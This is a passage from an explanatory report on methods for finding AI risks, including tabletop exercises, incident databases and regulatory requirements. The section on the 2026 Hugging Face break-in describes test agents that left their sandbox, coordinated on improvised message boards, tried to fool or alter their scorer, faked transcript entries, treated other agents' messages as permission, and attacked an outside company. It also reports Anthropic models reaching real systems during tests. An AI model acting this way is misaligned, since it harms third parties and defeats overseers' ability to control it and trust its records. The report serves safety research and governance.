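- Players wanted specific, practical advice to send to the organisations most at risk, which they found more useful than a broad public warning or silence.
- International negotiations were too slow for the crisis, and players had to weigh sharing intelligence with a few trusted allies against sharing it widely, possibly even with adversaries.

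Red-teaming FlowGPT alone could have shown that it helped with cyberattacks, but not that ministers might hesitate because they had paid for it, or that better safeguards on it would achieve much less once the competitor's model was available.

The organisers wrote some of these difficulties into the script. They decided that the state had funded FlowGPT, so the exercises are not evidence that governments will be in that position. The missing threshold is a different kind of finding, because an official can check whether their country has one. A tabletop exercise is most useful when it produces findings like this, which somebody can check against a real plan, law or list of phone numbers.

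### The Infinite Potential series

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Most of the exercises have 10 to 16 players, last two hours and require no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many groups.

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025, with players as the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

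In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if an AI agent had. They could hardly do both, so if they guessed wrong on the first day, the right response might no longer have been possible on the eighth. Some looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres.

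The players also asked for a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, and for a private channel to the Chinese government. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous robots themselves.

The players kept returning to the question of who did it, which is unsurprising because Smith and colleagues had withheld the answer and listed that uncertainty among the decisions to be made. The conflict between the two responses to China is more informative, because the players had to work that out themselves.

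RAND has since published accounts of several other scenarios. Its *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Another *Infinite Potential* report, on economic and societal impacts, covers 26 games. A separate synthesis covers 26 games about a period in which society, the economy and technical control might all break down.

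| Scenarios | Games | Period | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 2025 | Finding out who attacked, shutting down selected systems |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Slow attribution, poor coordination between federal and state officials |
| Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Job losses that outpace retraining, falling tax revenue, AI companies as powerful as governments |
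| Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, two on energy, Business and Civil Society | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Preparing for a breakdown of public trust, the economy and technical control |

The two sets of 26 may overlap, since both include Business and Civil Society games. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a biological scenario, Viral Uplift, which led to proposals for better disease surveillance and for monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities.

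The Societal Warfare games show why it matters which roles are represented. Players concluded that hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. That may be true, but all the players played senior national officials. Nobody played an unemployed worker deciding whether to join a protest, so the conclusion is the players' opinion about the public. Nobody played a state governor either, although RAND found that state and local officials might have to respond first.

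### Games in which players oppose one another

Everyone in these RAND exercises advises the same government. The criminals, the AI agents and the Chinese government follow a script. In an opposed game, other players control the rivals and pursue their goals.

The fever medicine story can illustrate the difference. Suppose the factory has 10,000 bottles left, and two wholesalers each need 5,000. In a discussion, both would probably agree to share. In a game with secret orders, each might order all 10,000 for fear that the other will. If the facilitator rules that the first order gets everything, half the country has no medicine while one warehouse holds twice what it needs. The game produces this shortage even though neither wholesaler wanted it and nobody wrote it into the story.

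Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game of this kind about AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In the first tabletop version, two teams played states, such as the United States and China, and two played technology companies.

In each turn, every team chose up to two actions of any kind and divided its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams committed to their choices before seeing what the others had done, and could keep those choices secret. The facilitator then worked out the results of all the moves at once, using each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. Some outcomes depended on a die roll.

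Rulings are harder in a game like this than in a discussion because players can try anything. If a state tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether it succeeds. Large military wargames may run for days and use a separate team of umpires, known as a white cell, but can take a year or more to plan. A decision game of an hour or two may need no rulings, since players only explain what they would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise too, so readers cannot tell from an event's label whether its players could thwart one another.

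In these games, teams often stole rivals' AI models or research secrets, and the victims frequently found out only near the end of the game. Companies emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Some games ended in disaster even though one side had done careful safety work, because the side that was behind started a war to stop it from deploying its AI.

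The last pattern is an example of a risk that testing one model cannot reveal, because a rival state could attack out of fear of a model that had passed every safety test. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between the competitors. Pausing development often helped too, though the facilitators thought this was perhaps less realistic.

These patterns come from three facilitators who also helped to design the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. Each first listed observations alone, and then a colleague who had not run any of the games led a discussion to combine the lists. That was a sensible precaution, but the three had already been exchanging lessons for years.

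The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. Of the 43 games, 19 were for university courses, training courses or student groups, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The facilitators report that players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Most players were European or American, so this is better evidence of what Western students of AI policy think about China than of what China would do.

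### From government exercises to company exercises

Tabletop exercises on foundation models have a short history. In August 2023, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues) listed them among measures that could reduce mistrust between states, alongside crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports. The list came from a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley.

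In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. HSToday, a news site about homeland security, reported that more than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an attack on a system that used AI. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir and from agencies such as the FBI. The exercise was meant to help write a playbook on how the companies and agencies would share information and work together. CISA held a second exercise that September and published the playbook in January 2025.

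Much less is public about the exercises that AI companies run internally. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

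The planning that Curi describes is mainly about politics. Company planners expect Democrats to try to shut down AI after such an event, and most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress beforehand. Executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to in a crisis. A company can learn from this how a disaster would affect its own prospects, rather than how the disaster would start or who would lose water. Curi doesn't say how many exercises were held or what they found, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has led a company to change a safeguard.

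### Why repeated games do not give probabilities

RAND designed all four Robot Insurgency games to include a rogue AI. The games therefore provide four observations of how a group discusses that crisis, but no evidence of how often it would happen.

Four groups is a very small sample. If four randomly sampled groups all raised the same problem, one could say with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 47 per cent of all such groups would raise it, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. These four were not a random sample, and Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario after seeing how earlier runs went.

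Agreement between games with different stories and players is somewhat better evidence. European officials facing FlowGPT and American players facing rogue agents both wanted an independent way to assess AI models, and RAND made a similar recommendation after its games about the economy. But RAND designed all these games in much the same way, and people who already work on AI policy may ask for the same measures in any crisis.

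The games can also change how likely people think an event is without giving them any new facts. After years of running Intelligence Rising, its facilitators say they worry much more about a military conflict over AI. The games alone cannot establish whether the facilitators used to underestimate this danger or now overestimate it because they have watched so many simulated wars.

### The choice of crisis and players

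Critics object that the designers choose the crisis and so determine much of what players find. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI. They justify the choice by the potential size of the harm, even though nobody knows how it might occur. That is a fair reason to run an exercise, but organisers should not count the chosen crisis as one of its findings.

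The format also favours sudden events. Players with two hours and two turns need something to respond to, and a harm that builds up over ten years rarely calls for an emergency response. Early in Intelligence Rising, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, but as the game went on they usually turned their attention to catastrophic risks. The facilitators think this shows players broadening their perspective, but it could also mean that players drop chronic risks as soon as something more dramatic happens. RAND's economic games deal with slower changes, such as a shrinking tax base, but only by turning them into a crisis.

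Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, argues that the games bring structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative. This is a persuasive reason to run exercises, since without them people would face the first crisis unrehearsed. But most of the feedback comes from other people in the room, who may share the designers' assumptions.

Another objection is that the players are not the people who would make the real decisions. Of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former government officials, and only seven of the 17 had held senior posts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Real ministers would also be short of sleep and have careers to protect.

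Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might think. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green described six conflicts to different groups and compared their predictions with what the parties had decided. People who simply thought about the conflict were right 28 per cent of the time, experts in game theory 37 per cent, and people who role-played it 64 per cent. Role-play may therefore be a good way to predict what rivals will do once a conflict has begun. It does not help estimate how likely a conflict is to begin, and there is no past crisis like Robot Insurgency to test whether the result carries over to AI.

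### Checking the results

Few people have compared an AI game with later events, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have started to. They designed the game with faster AI progress than they expected, to surprise the players, and by 2024 the faster pace had proved more accurate. They also built the game around large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and did not foresee how far start-ups would lead or the rise of companies that release open-weight models. This probably affected the games more than the choice of pace did, because players could not form alliances with companies the game left out. Researchers could now make a similar comparison between RAND's lists of missing capabilities and the obstacles that slowed people in the real incidents of 2026.

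It is also unclear whether exercises make people better at handling a later crisis. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had the impression that players' beliefs changed greatly, and were planning to report separately on surveys and interviews. Even in health emergencies, where exercises are routine, most research measures participants' knowledge or confidence soon after the exercise rather than their performance in a real emergency.

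Even when an exercise identifies a gap, people may not close it in time. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

Smith and colleagues propose running Robot Insurgency again with groups that have some of the abilities earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to trace an attack. If those groups still get stuck, the missing ability was probably not the main problem. Once the pharmacy regulator has added the chatbot company's number to its emergency plan, it can run a simpler test by calling the number on a Saturday night to see who answers.

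## Learning from incidents and everyday use

Tabletop exercises rehearse hypothetical crises, but once people are using a model, analysts can also study what actually went wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which people narrowly avoided harm. Incidents are unusually persuasive evidence of a risk because nobody has to argue that they could happen, but somebody may already have been hurt by the time analysts study them.

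### Why use reveals what testing misses

If a failure has probability p in each use, and uses are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer about medicines once in every million uses.

| Uses | Expected dangerous answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a large test) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
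| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous answer about once in a million uses. If 100 teams each ran 10,000 tests, about 99 of them would see no dangerous answers. The public would still get about 100 in the first 100 million uses.

The team with a clean result can turn the question round and ask how high p could be. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

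upper 95 per cent limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 dangerous answers, so the team can't distinguish a model that will fail 100 times from one that will fail 30,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests, 300 times as many as in Ofcom's fictional case.

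Red teamers can beat these odds for failures they suspect, because they can test for them directly. For failures nobody suspects, heavy use is often the first real test, but somebody still has to notice them. If users report one in every 100 dangerous answers, the developer will receive one report on average from those 100 million uses, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it will receive none.

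### From an event to the risk register

Suppose the boiler company from the hazard analysis workshop gets an angry phone call. A customer had emailed about her invoice and mentioned in the last line that she could smell gas, and nobody replied. A neighbour called an engineer in time. (The case is invented.) The company works through seven steps:

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the problem. The company's software didn't, because the AI agent that handles its email had filed the message and recorded the job as done.
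2. **Report.** The receptionist writes down what happened, which version of the agent was running, what it had access to and how many messages it handled that day.
3. **Classification.** The safety manager records a near miss, and marks it as a failure to act so that others can find it later.
4. **Reconstruction.** An engineer builds a timeline from the original logs, since the agent's own summary may be wrong. The message arrived at 6.40 on Friday evening, and the agent filed it under "invoices" a minute later.
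5. **Causes.** The agent had to file each message under one heading. Nobody had tested messages with two subjects, and nobody opened the invoices folder until Monday.
6. **Search for similar cases.** The engineer finds 14 other messages in which the agent ignored a second subject. One of them also mentioned gas.
7. **Change to the risk register.** The team adds "urgent information in a message about something else", with the evidence, the date and the name of the person responsible, and writes new tests.

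Workshop participants had already listed an unanswered message about gas as a hazard, but they had not considered the cause that the near miss revealed. The search gave the company a first idea of how often this happens.

In the sixth step, a company can also learn from failures that happened elsewhere. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, published a case study on matching past incidents to new uses of AI. A company can do this matching before it installs a system.

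### Two public collections compared

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to add. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the other large collection, which is automated.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public reports, mostly news, that editors find or the public submits | International news from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day |
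| What counts | Real-world harms and near harms, interpreted broadly | Events that caused harm, or that could plausibly lead to it |
| Who decides | Editors | Language models |
| Latest count | Entries numbered up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,533 in early December 2026 |
| Known biases | Media coverage and the editors' choice of research | Media coverage, warnings logged as hazards, some double counting |

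The OECD calls an event that could lead to harm an "AI hazard", which is not what "hazard" usually means in risk management.

The monitor starts with groups of news articles about the same event. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of the three articles about an event describe only a possible harm, the event is labelled a hazard. Finally, a model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and merges any duplicates.

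The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times as large, but it doesn't necessarily record ten times as much harm, because some entries are forecasts or duplicates. Of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings or forecasts, including a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could make global asset prices collapse. Another entry, classified as an incident, combined real attacks on Canadian government networks with a British test in which AI models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian attacks also had their own entry. In September the monitor had two entries for the same call by AI executives for slower development.

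Human editors introduce other distortions. About a tenth of the 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos prompted him to search local coverage and then work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search preserved cases that had received little or no attention outside Kosovo, but it also made the database's totals harder to interpret.

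Both collections depend on journalists, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* cautions that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents for this reason. The database's figures for past years also change as editors add old cases. The 2026 batch, for example, includes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

Trends in AI incidents are hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 figure by October. But the OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both could be true if people are using AI more and journalists are writing about it more. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks each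 theme's share of coverage. This helps show which themes are gaining media attention, but not necessarily which are causing more harm.

These collections are better for finding kinds of failure than for counting how often they happen. A developer about to release a customer-service agent can look up how earlier ones failed. One entry from May 2026 describes a Meta support bot that reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts. A single case like that is enough to justify adding a risk to a risk register, however many similar cases there are.

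### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and the agents were meant to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

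The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using such messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
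| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents had done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

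OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI published its own report the same day.

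**Causes.** OpenAI identified four patterns: agents cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The evidence of persistence is especially clear. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

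Within hours, agents worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read that a scorer might also check how they got the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool or alter the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any agent's score.

The two reports differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure their task was impossible. Keeping answers off the internet would help a good deal if OpenAI's emphasis is right. If METR's is right, it would help less than removing broken tasks and rewarding agents that stop and say when a task is broken. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and say so.

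**Coordination.** About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided the work, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, a few refused to take part and more than 90 per cent quickly joined, although many of those that joined had written that the attack was outside their task.

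These agents were not independent of one another, although the formula for rare failures assumes they are. Once one agent had set up the main board, others found it and copied what they read there. When a failure can spread like this, one rare failure can lead to hundreds more, and testing agents one at a time will miss the spread.

The test ran without many of the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. However, a hundred times as many uses would cancel out that improvement. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had used what it learned from the investigation to make a monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the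 claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch something unfamiliar.

### What the investigation added to the list of risks

Anyone who keeps a risk register could reasonably take these entries from the two reports:

- A test can harm people outside the company that runs it.
- Agents that are supposed to work alone may find one another and achieve things that none could achieve separately.
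- An impossible task becomes a hazard if the agent has no acceptable way to give up.
- An agent may treat another agent's message as permission. One stopped because it doubted that it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.
- Agents may tamper with the records that investigators depend on. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all those that the investigators found were obvious, small-scale trials.

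Researchers had discussed most of these problems separately. OpenAI points out that AI systems were already cheating to gain rewards a decade ago. Interactions between agents had received less attention, and few of the documents in MIT's AI Risk Repository covered them. The investigation documented a case in which several of these problems made one another worse.

The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on what happened. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They could check only some of its work by hand. They also had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators,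 writes that the attacking agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their efforts to falsify records were mostly aimed at the automatic scorer.

### A pattern across companies

Other AI companies had similar incidents that year. Anthropic found that its models had reached real systems during tests. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), the company blamed an evaluation in which its model Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected to the internet. The evaluation's fictional target also had the name of a real website.

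Tim Hua, writing on the forum LessWrong, disputed Anthropic's first account. He argued that all three models had rationalised what they did, and urged the company to examine the models' internal states before deciding what they had believed. The risk register needs an entry about badly configured tests even if the models really took the targets for fictional, and another about the models themselves if they ignored signs that the targets were real. Anthropic listed a similar question as unanswered in August, and METR was planning an independent review.

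Several of these events at different companies were traced to one outside testing contractor. A company that looked only at its own logs could reasonably have recorded a single configuration mistake. Someone has to compare the cases to see the common supplier, and then one correction at the contractor can protect all its clients. The comparison also has to separate events that merely look alike. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later described some other incidents, including one involving a contractor, as unconnected to the Hugging Face attack.

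Replacing one contractor would probably not be enough. During a safety test run by another firm, Trajectory Labs, in late October 2026, agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, according to the AI Incident Database. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. The more general hazard seems to be a capable agent with a difficult task and some route to the outside world.

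### Studying ordinary use

Incident analysis begins after somebody has noticed a problem. Developers can also look for problems in conversations that nobody has complained about.

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations without invading users' privacy. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a similar approach to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion or writing a personal message that the user then sent unchanged. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and users rated the worrying conversations more favourably than others.

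That is rare direct evidence on a chronic risk. A rate of one in 2,000, for example, would mean 50,000 severe cases in 100 million conversations. A developer that relied on users' ratings would be misled. But the researchers measured the potential for harm, because a transcript doesn't show what the user did next. The minimum group size that protects privacy may also hide the first few examples of a new problem.

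Threat-intelligence reports describe deliberate misuse. A developer's investigators look for accounts that break its rules, work out which belong to the same people, ban the accounts and publish what they learned. Governments and security companies do similar work from the victims' side. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attackers had used AI agents to speed up and expand attacks on federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. The warning gives people who estimate cyber risk evidence about the number and speed of attacks, which no benchmark can provide.

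A developer can see only the accounts on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. If criminals switch to a model they run on their own computers, the developer can no longer see what they do. A fall in the number of banned accounts could therefore mean that misuse has declined or only that it is better hidden.

In a flaw report, a user or outside researcher tells the developer about a fault in the model. A good report includes the model version, the prompt, the output and how often the problem recurs, so the developer can reproduce the fault. In April 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although its pre-release tests had looked good. Red teamers who judge one answer at a time can easily miss excessive agreement, but people who use a model every day notice that it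 has changed.

Some faults are visible only when many people report them. In July 2026 Discord, a messaging service, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users because its automated moderation had misjudged harmless images. Each user could have assumed that their ban was an isolated mistake. A company that records appeals in a common format might spot the pattern after 20 appeals.

### Gaps in the record

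People usually learn from an incident only after it has caused harm, and the main remedy is to report near misses as well. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report close calls to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report. OpenAI's case is a strong argument for doing something similar with AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. One team had seen the message board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

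**Incidents that attract publicity are more likely to be reported.** A deepfake of a president will reach an incident database sooner than an AI's wrong answer about a tenant's rights. The OECD, which draws on news sources, plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions. These would help with cases that journalists overlook, though people who can't afford a lawyer would still be under-represented.

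**The number of uses is often unknown.** Of the 148 entries that Atherton lists, seven involve Waymo's driverless taxis and three involve those of its competitor Zoox. If Waymo had carried 20 times as many passengers (an invented figure), Zoox would have almost nine times as many entries per passenger. The same problem affects chatbots, and developers could largely solve it by publishing how many conversations each model handles.

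**Slow harms produce no single event to record**, so they tend to enter a database only when something datable happens, such as a lawsuit. In December 2026 the OECD's monitor logged a lawsuit in which American parents claim that Google's AI tools in schools are eroding children's critical thinking. If the parents are right, the harm built up over many lessons, but the database recorded it only on the day they went to court. Studies of ordinary use can begin earlier, but a study of this harm would also need to follow the children's progress outside the chatbot.

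Incident reports now arrive faster than people can carefully classify them by hand, so MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. People can then search thousands of reports by cause or severity, but someone still needs to read the original report before changing a safeguard because of it.

**Companies control the records.** OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and six closely matched questions that METR had already proposed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They state that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important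 to their conclusions. One of those redactions concerns how the main model was trained and used. They also acknowledge that, while editing, they kept in mind that treating OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

METR wants later investigations to go further, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts first. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted AI investigators to have the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested legislation if companies refuse.

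Voluntary access worked fairly well here, partly because OpenAI kept supplying more data when the investigators asked. A company with more to hide could decline. Some laws now mandate reporting of serious incidents, but this addresses the problem only if the reporting threshold is low enough. In late May, when an OpenAI team first saw an agent using the message board, nobody outside the company had been harmed. A duty to report only after harm would not have applied until the agents were already inside somebody else's systems.

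## What regulators and AI developers require and do

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to look for risks before release and to report serious incidents. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are specific to these models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the models.

### The EU Code of Practice

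Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

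The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules on systemic risk. Signatories identify risks in five steps:

1. **Compile a list** of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". They have to consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to public mental health and concentration of power.
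2. **Analyse each risk's nature and sources.** Possible sources include an ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and a large number of users.
3. **Decide which risks are systemic.**
4. **Add four specified risks**, whatever the first three steps produced. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.
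5. **Develop scenarios** for every risk on the final list. Their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate".

The Code's fixed list of risks stops a developer from deciding that cyberattacks are not its concern, but the list is short. Experts in MIT's Delphi study rated power centralisation almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, yet the Code includes it only as an example to consider in the first step.

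A developer can drop slow harms from consideration at the third step. Suppose it lists the risk that students learn less because a chatbot does their homework. It could then argue that older, weaker models do the same damage, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The Code also supports the counterargument that a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the number of users.

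Signatories must also gather "model-independent information", using "methods such as" web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and public consultations. These methods include forms of horizon scanning, expert elicitation and incident analysis, but not tabletop exercises or hazard analysis workshops. The list gives only examples, so developers may use other methods and no single method is compulsory. A developer could claim to have complied after a few hours of web searches, although it would have to defend that search as appropriate for the risk.

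Other provisions are stricter. Signatories must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours" in their model evaluations. They must consider near misses as well as serious incidents, and may have to reassess their own safety framework after a near miss involving another company's similar model. They must also forecast when they will have a model that passes the next danger level.

The experts who led the drafting of these rules also warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the Commission's AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit.

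The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal information requests later that month. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

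### American guidance and state laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Most risk identification happens under "map", where an organisation describes the system's purpose, setting and likely effects on people, using sources such as public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Under "measure", NIST recommends regularly tracking unanticipated risks.

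In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks that the technology creates or worsens. They include weapons, invented facts, privacy, bias and intellectual property. One category, "human-AI configuration", includes overreliance and emotional attachment. A company that used the profile as a checklist would therefore be prompted to consider the students' homework, which it would not be if it used the EU's four specified risks. The profile has no separate category for loss of control.

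California and New York have binding laws for large developers.

| | EU Code | NIST framework and profile | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Named risks | Four specified risks | Twelve | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks |
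| Search for other risks | Required | Recommended | Only for catastrophic risks | Only for catastrophic risks |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |

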